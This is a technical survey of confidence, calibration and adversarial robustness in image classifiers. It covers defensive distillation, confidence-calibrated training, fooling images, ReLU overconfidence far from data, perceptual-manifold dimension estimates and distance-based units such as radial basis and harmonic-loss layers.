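Defensive distillation applies temperature during training instead of afterwards. A first network trains with its logits divided by a large T, such as 100. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's softmax outputs at the same temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1 after training. In the original tests, the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

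Carlini and Wagner found that the second network learns much larger logits, which offset the division by the temperature T. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482 with T = 100, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. When T is set back to 1, the softmax outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that standard computer arithmetic often rounds them to exactly those values. When that happens, the gradient of the loss is exactly zero, so attacks that follow the gradient have no direction to move in.

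Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses the logits directly, and it succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the temperature used in training was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with the average distance to an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance to a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. They describe the attack as only slightly less effective on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, though the distance nearly doubled. Even so, most of the apparent protection came from the distilled network's extreme confidence, which disabled the earlier attacks.

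### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with networks of the same design that they trained without any defence. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The robust networks were less confident overall, and their confidence helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones, even under this attack.

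That advantage depended on the attack. Against the Square attack, which makes random changes and doesn't use gradients, confidence was about as useful for detecting errors in ordinary networks as in robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that robust networks overfit to the kind of attack used in their training.

A network can be less overconfident without being better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues report an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on clean images and 0.19 for robust ones, but the first figure can't be a standard ECE. If a network is right 95% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, so overconfidence alone can't push its ECE above 0.05. The direction of the difference is more credible than its size, although Grabinski and colleagues say that robust networks are not always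 better calibrated on clean data.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found the opposite across a broader and more diverse set of networks, where adversarial training made calibration worse. With networks similar to some of those in the earlier study, it reproduced the earlier finding that robust networks are better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.27 for ordinary networks.

One possible reason is that robust networks are underconfident. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks are 60% to 70% confident on the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while the robust networks in Bunzel's survey were right on 87% of clean images on average. A network with both properties would be right far more often than its confidence implies. Lowering a network's confidence improves its calibration only if the network was overconfident.

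### Training for low confidence near the data

Standard adversarial training asks the network to be fully confident in the correct class everywhere within the size limit, but it sets no target beyond the limit. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead train the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. For a perturbation δ, a limit e and K classes, the target is a mixture that gives weight λ to the correct class and spreads the rest evenly over all K classes, where

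λ = (1 − size of δ / e)^10

With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% for a clean image, 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of the limit, and 10.1% when it is half the limit. At that point, all ten classes have almost the same target probability. Half of each training batch is clean images with their usual labels. The training attack looks for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest confidence.

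This approach allows wrong regions to remain close to the data, as long as confidence is low there. The classifier then rejects any input below a confidence threshold, set so that it accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. Stutz and colleagues trained networks against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03 and tested them with several attacks, including some designed to produce confident mistakes. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10 after rejection, except in the first row, where the classifiers had to accept every image:

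| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity limit 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity limit 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 limit 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Total absolute change up to 24 | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% |

The new method did better than adversarial training on clean images and much better against attacks measured in other norms, but slightly worse against the attack that both had trained on. More than half of the accepted inputs in each attacked case were still misclassified. The benefit was much clearer on MNIST. When the L-infinity limit rose from 0.3, the size used in training, to 0.4, the adversarially trained network's error rate rose from 1.7% to 100%, while the confidence-calibrated network's rose only from 7.4% to 11.9%.

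Low confidence also made the networks harder to test. On photographs of house numbers, the best single attack on the confidence-calibrated network caused a 23.6% error rate, but combining 84 runs of seven attacks raised it to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the error rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Testing with only one attack would therefore have made the confidence-calibrated network look much better than it was, and a larger set of attacks might raise its error rate further.

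Stutz and colleagues also give an example in which standard adversarial training unavoidably lowers accuracy. Suppose there are only two inputs, exactly e apart, and they belong to different classes. Adversarial training pushes the classifier toward high confidence in both classes at both points, so the best it can do is predict the more common class for both. Their method can classify both inputs correctly if λ at distance e is small enough, because the clean labels then outweigh the nearly even targets for perturbed inputs.

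### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker who can't reach the boundary can still change the confidence. In the illustration with the boundary 0.2 away, a perturbation of length 0.19 reduces the gap from 10 to 0.5 and the confidence from 99.995% to 62%. The answer is still correct, so a test of robust accuracy with a limit of 0.19 would count the image as robust. But if a hospital sends every case below 90% confidence to a doctor, the attack would send this one to a doctor when it otherwise wouldn't have gone. A perturbation in the opposite direction could make an uncertain answer look certain.

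*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* generates images that a network classifies correctly but with low confidence, and adds them to the training data to make its confidence more stable. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) develops attacks on the calibration of graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. The attacks alter the graph to change a network's confidence without changing its answer.

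*CalCErt* (2026) tries to certify how well calibrated a medical image classifier will remain under any L2 perturbation within a given limit, without retraining it. Useful guarantees are difficult because the logit gap can change quickly. With two classes, confidence changes fastest at the boundary, where its slope is a quarter of the gap's. If the gap can change by up to 50 per unit of distance, a perturbation of length 0.01 can shift a class's probability by at most 12.5 percentage points. At a length of 0.08, which is less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit, the bound rises to 100 points and no longer guarantees anything.

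## Confidence far from real data and how much space it covers

Adversarial examples lie close to real images, but networks can be just as confident about images that resemble nothing, partly because the logits of a ReLU network keep growing with distance from the data. Measuring how much of the input space gets confident answers is harder, and the most ambitious attempt so far, from 2026, is open to serious objections.

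### Unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would assign to a chosen class with as much confidence as possible, whether or not the images looked like anything. One method was gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the class's probability, and another was an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters images at random and keeps the ones that score highest. Networks trained on ImageNet or MNIST classified some of the resulting images with 99.99% confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. For example, one network classified white noise as a lion with near certainty.

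*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) describes a test with two networks that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. Some of the "fooling images" evolved for one network also fooled the other, so the weakness doesn't depend entirely on the random details of one training run.

According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015), adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class made an ImageNet network much harder to fool. On MNIST, however, an evolutionary algorithm still produced many unrecognisable images that the retrained network classified with 99.99% confidence.

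### Why confidence tends to 100%

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become almost fully confident far from the data. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with average and max pooling.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear while the same units stay active. In each such piece of the input space, the logit of class k is

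z_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k

for some vector v_k and number a_k. Each unit's state adds one linear inequality that x must satisfy, so a piece is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. There are finitely many pieces, because a finite number of units has a finite number of on-off patterns.

Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin along a straight ray. The ray can't leave a convex piece and come back, because the segment between any two points of a convex piece lies inside it. Since there are finitely many pieces, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

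In that last piece, let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over any other class j is

α × (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed, so the lead over every other class grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1.

This argument works only if v_k·x is strictly larger than the others. If no two classes have the same vector v in the same piece, ties occur only for inputs on a finite number of flat surfaces, which have no volume, so the theorem holds for "almost any" direction. Hein and colleagues consider identical vectors hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't prevent the high confidence, because the largest logit's lead still grows without limit, only more slowly.

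The theorem guarantees nothing about valid images, because it assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, and pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, random noise has a length of about 32, and no valid image is longer than 55.4. The largest of the noise's 3,072 values is also so close to 1 that making the noise 0.1% brighter usually pushes that value over the limit.

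Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by the smallest α that produced 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1 to make them valid images again, and counted how many still produced more than 95% confidence. "Retrained" refers to networks trained with their remedy, described below. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
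|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median α, ordinary network | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Still over 95% after clipping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Median α, retrained network | 3 × 10^15 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Still over 95% after clipping | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

So ordinary networks are confident about some valid images that are far from the data, even though the theorem doesn't require it. But these images are no longer typical noise. At α = 8.1, 88% of the values are above 1 before clipping, so the clipped image is mostly white.

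### Training networks to be unsure

The simplest version of the remedy makes half of each training batch noise and penalises the network for being confident about it. The noise comes from shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing values at random, then blurring the result. The stronger version attacks each noise image before training on it, searching for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value that make the network most confident.

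The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. All three misclassified between 8.4% and 8.9% of the ordinary test images.

| Images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
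| Attacked noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 test images | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise lowered the network's confidence on plain noise, but an attack could still find nearby inputs that the network classified with high confidence. Training on noise altered by such an attack prevented this. That training made no difference for CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images than noise does.

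It also reduced average confidence on attacked test images, which the network had never trained on, but not in a way that would help to detect them. If we pick one clean image and one attacked image at random, the clean one gets the higher confidence only 51% of the time. (The attack could change each value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit.)

The retrained networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem still applies to them. On CIFAR-100, an α of 9.9 was enough with or without the remedy. To change how a network behaves far from the data, we have to change its design.

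Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, did so with an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary extra class has no special advantage far from the data, because its logit grows in proportion to distance like all the rest. Let g_1 to g_m be the outputs of the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of these outputs, but the new one is a weighted sum of their squares:

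z_none = w_1 g_1² + w_2 g_2² + … + w_m g_m² + b

All the weights w must be positive. If the outputs g grow tenfold, the ordinary logits grow about tenfold and the extra class's logit grows about a hundredfold, so it eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues proved that no ordinary class's confidence can then tend to 100%, and that in a ReLU network the extra class has the highest logit far out in almost every direction. They trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

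To test this, they multiplied random noise by 10,000 and set each network's threshold so that it accepted 95% of real test images. Ordinary networks accepted more than 99% of the noise, and networks with the squared class accepted none. On CIFAR-10, networks with an ordinary extra class accepted an average of 20% over five runs, with an error margin of 20 points. This would happen if one run accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none, so whether an ordinary extra class works at this distance seems to depend on chance.

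On valid images, the squares made little difference. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1%, a network with an ordinary extra class accepted 5.7%, and one with a squared extra class accepted 6.0%. The benefit on these images comes from having an extra class and examples to train it on.

Rashid and colleagues also point out that networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input, don't have this problem because their logits stay bounded. But bounded logits don't guarantee low confidence, because one class's logit can still be much larger than the others.

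### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues used dimension to study how much of the cube gets confident answers, which none of the above establishes. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images in the cube that the network assigns to that class with confidence above a threshold, usually 0.9.

Each sample from a perceptual manifold starts as an image of uniformly random noise. Gradient ascent on the class's log-probability then changes the image, with its values clipped to the range from 0 to 1 after each step, until the confidence passes the threshold. Two methods estimate the manifold's dimension from up to a million of these samples.

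The participation ratio uses the variances λ_1 to λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is m.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates a set's dimension, d, from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. The share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ^−d. Half the samples should have a ratio above 1.035 if d is 20, and above 1.0014 if d is 500. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d, so it gives only a lower bound on d for high-dimensional sets.

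They also tested OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description, and noise about 0.25. They required a score of at least 0.6.

| Set of images | D | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
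| Standard CIFAR-10 network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| LSUN photographs (rooms and other scenes) | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, descriptions of those scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Standard ResNet-50, one ImageNet class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

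Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. In their view, networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would, and they propose that this causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set fills most of the input space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

A simplified model supports the argument. Replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point of the cube, and let R be the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

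(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With D = 3,072 and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The 50 comes from simulation. The formula gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball.

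### The trend across 18 networks

If high-dimensional perceptual manifolds cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension that lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracies ranged from 0% to over 70%.

Both predictions held. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the two-nearest-neighbours estimate was about 150. The average squared distance from the starting noise to the sample was close to zero for the networks with the highest dimensions and about 600 for those with the lowest, which is more than the 512 between two random points. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

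The samples changed too. Those from standard networks look like static, as do those from a network with 43% robust accuracy, whose participation ratios range from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. But a network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. It did so even though every search started from noise and nothing in the procedure favours realistic pictures.

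Even there, the samples matched real images poorly. The directions in which they varied most were hardly closer to those of photographs than expected by chance.

When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs instead of noise, the distances to the "truck" set were slightly shorter. Networks whose set was far from noise also had a set far from photographs. The two-nearest-neighbours estimates of dimension kept rising with more samples, but the order of the networks stayed the same. They also gave CLIP a string of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj", as a description, and the dimension was as high as for real descriptions. Since no photograph matches that string, they take the result as further evidence of misalignment. It also means the estimate doesn't depend on the concept.

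### Dimension is not volume

Strictly speaking, all these sets have the full 3,072 dimensions, because a network's confidence changes continuously. If it is 95% for one image, it is above 90% for every image close enough to that one, in every direction. This is true of every network, however robust.

The set of images that people would call cats also has 3,072 dimensions, because a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat when faint noise is added. The figures of 10 and 20 describe the pictures in a collection, whereas 3,060 describes images that a search found by optimizing the network's output. A fair comparison would need a similar search for all the images that people would call cats.

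The estimates measure how samples spread out, and a set can spread in almost every direction while having almost no volume. For example, the images in the cube whose average pixel value is within a billionth of 0.5 form a thin sheet with a participation ratio of about 3,071. The sheet usually lies within about 0.3 of a random image, but it contains less than a millionth of the cube's volume. It could be made even thinner without changing its dimension or moving it away from other images. A network of thin tubes could also pass close to every point and have very little volume.

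Two classes can't both have more than 90% of the probability at the same point, so the ten CIFAR-10 sets don't overlap, and their average volume is at most a tenth of the cube. But even a very small set can be close to most points in the cube. By the concentration theorems for the cube, if a set contains only 10^-20 of the volume, 99% of all points are within a Euclidean distance of about 5 from it.

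The simplified model has the same weakness. If the ellipsoid's radii are close to zero, the formula gives D/6 for every d, so high dimension alone doesn't bring the ellipsoid closer to a random image. The distance falls only because the radii are large. With radii between 6 and 30, the full-dimensional ellipsoid has about 10^275 times the volume of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues chose these radii to match an estimate of a real network's perceptual manifold, but that manifold lies inside the cube and can't be larger than it.

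Researchers can estimate volumes more directly, at least for small networks. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted a method from physics that counts how many states of a system have each energy. They used it to estimate how many of all possible images receive each output from a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The sampler counts how often each output value occurs and steers towards values with low counts. On 5 by 5 black-and-white images, where they could check all 33 million possibilities, its estimates were almost exactly right.

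On full-size digits, the great majority of possible images had a logit of around −55, which means near certainty that the image is a 0. Real test images had logits between −20 and 12. Liu and colleagues estimated that images with a logit of −20 are rarer than the majority by a factor of e^2000, or about 10^869, and that images with a logit of 18 are rarer by e^5500. The second figure can't be right, because only about e^4347 images of this size are possible, so we should treat the estimates as rough.

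If these volume estimates are even roughly right, images confidently classified as 0 fill almost the whole cube, while those confidently classified as 1 fill almost none of it. Estimates of dimension might not reveal this difference, because they can be close to the maximum for both sets. The experiment also supports the claim that networks accept far more images as digits than people do. Liu and colleagues inspected hundreds of sampled images, including some whose logits matched those of real digits, and none looked like a digit.

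### Samples that inherit their starting noise

Salvatore and colleagues' sampling method is a more serious problem for the headline figure. On a standard network, the search stops a short distance from its starting noise. The samples are then still almost pure random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions regardless of the network.

Noise alone would give an expected participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N) for N independent images. With a million images, this is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. The reported figures for standard networks are about 3,060 and over 130,000.

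Images of one solid colour vary in only three dimensions, so equally short searches starting from them would have given a participation ratio of about 3. Starting from photographs would have given a ratio of about 10, like that of the photographs themselves. Salvatore and colleagues ran searches from photographs, but used them to compare distances, not dimensions.

For standard networks, then, the participation ratio mostly reflects how close the region is to the starting points. The short distances from photographs confirm this closeness, but it is the fact the theory was supposed to explain. This objection applies less to CLIP at the smaller image size, whose ratio of 2,650 is well below that of noise, and doesn't apply to the most robust networks, whose samples had moved far from their starting points.

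Even for those networks, a low participation ratio doesn't mean that most directions have disappeared. Suppose we take random noise and add a pattern that varies in only ten directions and accounts for just under a fifth of the total variance. The ratio falls from 3,072 to about 250, although all the original noise is still there.

### What the correlation can show

The 90% confidence threshold complicates the comparison between networks, because standard networks routinely reach it and robust ones rarely do. A robust network's perceptual manifold therefore leaves out many real photographs of the class, and a search has to go farther to reach it. Multiplying all of a robust network's logits by ten would enlarge its perceptual manifolds without changing its robust accuracy, so some of the trend may come from differences in confidence.

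For some of the more robust networks, the search succeeded only with added noise or momentum, and in two cases a network never reached the threshold for one of the classes.

In an earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) start from a training image of a different class rather than from noise. They choose d random directions and search only the images they can reach from that image by combining those directions. Two flat surfaces in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if the search usually succeeds once d reaches some value d*, the class's region has an effective dimension of about D − d*. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was over 3,000 for every class, so about 70 random directions or fewer were enough.

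This again depends on how close the region is. The theory behind the method is based on how large the region looks from the starting image, and a nearby region looks larger than a distant one of the same size. An attacker limited to m random directions needs a perturbation about √(D/m) times as long as the shortest one. With 50 directions, the factor is about eight, so if the shortest perturbation has length 0.25, the attacker needs a length of only about 2. The search as described also doesn't limit pixel values, so it can go outside the cube, where ReLU networks tend to be confident anyway.

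Fort and colleagues found that networks whose regions had higher dimensions lost less accuracy on test images with added random noise, and did better on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption. Regions also had higher dimensions in wider networks and in networks trained on more data. The exception was averaging the outputs of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

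Together, the two results make it hard to argue that low dimension makes a network robust in general. They don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns corruption and the other deliberate attacks, and they estimate dimension differently.

Robustness could also be the cause of low dimension instead of its result. Adversarial training pushes boundaries away from the data. The searches then have to travel farther, so their samples lose more of the starting noise and share more structure, which lowers the participation ratio. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train networks specifically to reduce the dimension of their perceptual manifolds and then measure their robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that training could aim for this, but none of their 18 networks were trained that way.

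## How distance-based units respond

The logits of a ReLU network keep growing as the input moves far from the data, so the network's confidence approaches 100%. A distance-based unit, whose output depends on the distance from the input to a stored point, can instead have an output that shrinks to almost zero far from that point. Researchers have therefore often proposed such units as a remedy for adversarial examples and for confident answers to noise. Whether they help depends on how the classifier turns distances into probabilities, and on whether it measures distances between images or between the outputs of a hidden layer.

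### Units that store a point

The best-known distance-based unit is the radial basis unit. It stores a point called its centre and outputs

exp(−d² / 2s²)

where d is the straight-line distance from the input to the centre. The bandwidth s sets how quickly the output falls. It is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of s and 0.01 at a distance of 3s. The function is also called a Gaussian kernel. A weighted sum, by contrast, gives its largest outputs to the inputs farthest out on one side of a flat boundary.

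A prototype classifier stores one or more typical points, called prototypes, for each class. In its simplest form, it assigns an input to the class of the nearest prototype.

Distance-based units are older than the study of adversarial examples. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, recount that LeNet-5, the 1998 network for reading handwritten digits, ended in a layer that measured the distance from the image's features to a stored pattern for each character. In 2003 other researchers replaced that layer with softmax, which was slightly more accurate, trained faster, and became the standard.

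### Two ways to turn distances into logits

One design uses the negative squared distance to each class's prototype as that class's logit, divided by a shared 2s². If c_k is the prototype of class k, its logit is

−‖x − c_k‖² / 2s² = (−‖x‖² + 2 x·c_k − ‖c_k‖²) / 2s²

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax. That leaves a linear classifier, like the nearest-point one in Gao and colleagues' example. Its confidence tends to 100% as x moves away from the data in almost any direction. If each class has its own s, the squared terms no longer cancel, but far from the data the confidence still tends to 100%, now for the class with the largest s.

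In the other design, each logit is a weighted sum of radial basis units. For an input far from every centre, all the units output almost zero, so the logits are almost equal.

The difference appears even in one dimension. Suppose two classes have prototypes at 1 and −1, and s is 1. In the second design, each class has one unit with a weight of 5. The table shows each classifier's confidence as the input moves away from the prototype at 1.

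| Input | Negative squared distances as logits | Weighted radial basis units as logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 66% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 50.04% |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 50% |

The first classifier is least confident at the prototype itself and becomes more confident as the input looks less like anything it has stored.

Hein and colleagues proved how far away an input must be for the second design to be unsure. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest centre. Every unit then outputs at most exp(−r²/2s²). For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these sums. No logit gap can exceed A × exp(−r²/2s²). With K classes, every softmax output is within ε of 1/K if

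r² ≥ 2s² × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, an ε of 0.01 and an A of 10, all the outputs lie between 9% and 11% when r is at least 3.1s. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases the required distance only to 4.3s, because A appears inside a logarithm.

The theorem assumes that the classes have no constant terms. With constant terms, the network's confidence on distant inputs approaches the softmax of those constants alone. If one of ten classes has a constant 5 higher than the others, the network will be 94% confident in that class for all very distant inputs.

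The theorem also doesn't limit how quickly the answer can change near the data. A radial basis unit is steepest at distance s from its centre, where its slope is 0.61/s, so the logit gap can change by up to 0.61 × A/s per unit of distance. With A = 1,000 and s = 5, this limit is about 120, more than twice the slope of 50 in the earlier example, where softmax gave high confidence just past the decision boundary. Such a network can assign low confidence to static and still have regions next to its training images where it is confident in the wrong answer.

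### Confident answers to noise

The first design can be very confident even about inputs that are almost equally far from every prototype. If two prototypes and an input are random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube, the squared distance from the input to each prototype is about 512, because almost all distances between random points in this cube are close to 22.6.

The two squared distances are not exactly equal, however. Their difference in each coordinate averages zero and has a variance of 1/15. The variances add up to 204.8 over 3,072 coordinates, so the total difference has a standard deviation of 14.3. Its absolute value is larger than 9.7 half the time.

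Softmax depends on the absolute difference between logits, not the relative difference. If the logits are the negative squared distances (2s² = 1), a difference of 9.7 gives the nearer of the two classes a probability of 99.99%, even though 9.7 is less than 2% of 512.

As the number of dimensions increases, the relative difference between the squared distances shrinks but the absolute difference grows. For an ImageNet-sized picture, the squared distances are about 25,000 and the median difference is 68. That is under 0.3% of the squared distance, but it is enough to produce a confidence that computers round to 100%.

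The input in this example is also very close to the boundary, which is the flat surface midway between the prototypes. Its distance from that surface is the gap divided by twice the distance between the prototypes, or 9.7/45.3 = 0.21. An input that coincides with a prototype is 11.3 from the boundary. So a prototype classifier can be robust for images close to their own prototype, but images far from all prototypes are easy to push across the boundary.

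### Using ratios instead of differences

A recent alternative to softmax avoids this sensitivity to absolute differences. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, define the probability of class k as

p_k = (1/d_k^n) / (1/d_1^n + 1/d_2^n + … + 1/d_K^n)

where d_k is the distance to the prototype of class k, and n is a number chosen before training. This is the same as softmax with logits of −n × log d_k, so it depends only on the ratios between distances. Doubling every distance changes nothing.

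The recommended n is about √D, where D is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, because the relative differences between random distances shrink in proportion to 1/√D. Using all 3,072 dimensions gives an n of 55 and, in the noise example, a confidence of 63% instead of 99.99%. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in an estimated 20 dimensions, which gives an n of 4.5 and a confidence of 51% in the same example.

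Confidence also returns to uniform far from the prototypes. The distances to two prototypes cannot differ by more than the distance between the prototypes, so their ratio tends to 1 as the input moves away from both. In the example on a line, with n = 2, the confidence is 80% at x = 3, 60% at x = 10 and 51% at x = 100. This decline is much slower than with radial basis units. Confidence has the same limit when the distances are between features computed by a ReLU network, as long as those features keep growing along the ray.

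For a given set of features and prototypes, the ratios change the confidence but not the boundary. The most probable class is still the one with the nearest prototype, so in the noise example a step of 0.21 still changes the answer.

Distance-based units may lead to different features because they change which weights minimize the loss. Ordinary training pushes the weights to keep growing, but the harmonic loss on an example reaches zero when its features coincide with the prototype of its class, so the weights have a finite target. Baek and colleagues found that the weights of a one-layer network trained on MNIST with harmonic loss look like digits. Its accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 92.50% for softmax. A small GPT-2 language model trained with harmonic loss reached a validation loss of 3.146, compared with 3.159 for the standard version, but its learning rate was ten times as high.

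One claimed advantage of the harmonic layer is weaker than it looks. In a toy problem with five classes of one point each, the harmonic layer can pick out a point surrounded by the other four, and the softmax layer it is compared with can't. But that softmax layer has no constant terms. With them, it could solve the problem too, because a nearest-prototype classifier is linear.

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) tests several alternatives to straight-line distance on image and language tasks. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, was the most reliable. Straight-line distance was rarely the best, and ordinary softmax training remained a strong competitor on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the image datasets. With cosine distance, however, confidence no longer returns to uniform as an input to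 a ReLU network moves away along a ray. The direction of the input's features converges, so confidence approaches a constant that may be high. Neither paper's main experiments include adversarial attacks, so we don't know whether harmonic training moves boundaries away from the data.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Radial basis units are useful only if their bandwidth suits the distances between data points. The table shows a unit's output for a random point 22.6 from its centre, the slope of the output there, and the typical difference between the outputs of two such units.

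| Bandwidth s | Output | Slope per unit of distance | Typical difference between two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10^-112 | 10^-110 | below 10^-100 |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |

With s = 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both the output and the slope to exactly zero, so gradient descent can't move the centre towards the data. With s = 100, the unit outputs nearly the same value for every image. The slope at this distance is greatest when s = 16, which is the distance divided by √2.

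In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) suggest setting the initial bandwidth so that a fairly long distance in the data produces a small output, such as 0.01. For random points in our cube, this would give an s of about 7.5. When they then let training adjust each unit's bandwidth, some became so small that those units stopped learning before their centres reached useful positions.

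### Attacks that stop for lack of a gradient

A zero gradient also stops a gradient-based attack, as it did with defensive distillation, so a network can look robust even when a small perturbation would make its answer wrong.

Taking the logarithm of a single radial basis unit's output keeps the gradient from vanishing far from the centre. The logarithm is −d²/2s², where d is the distance from the centre and s is the unit's width, so its gradient grows with distance and always points straight at the centre. An attacker who knows the centres doesn't need a gradient and can just move the image towards a centre of the wrong class.

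Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, met this problem while attacking classifiers that reject inputs far from their stored points. Their attacks often got stuck inside a rejection region, where the gradients were close to zero. They made three changes to the attack:

- It raises the score of the best wrong class and ignores the "reject" class, so that it doesn't count a rejected image as a success.
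- It computes the gradient on a copy of the classifier with wider kernels.
- It tries a range of step sizes, each twice the last, and keeps the one that works best.

They also recommend checking any such experiment by raising the limit on perturbation size. With a large enough perturbation, an attacker can replace the image with a real one from another class, so accuracy under attack should fall to zero as the limit grows. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing.

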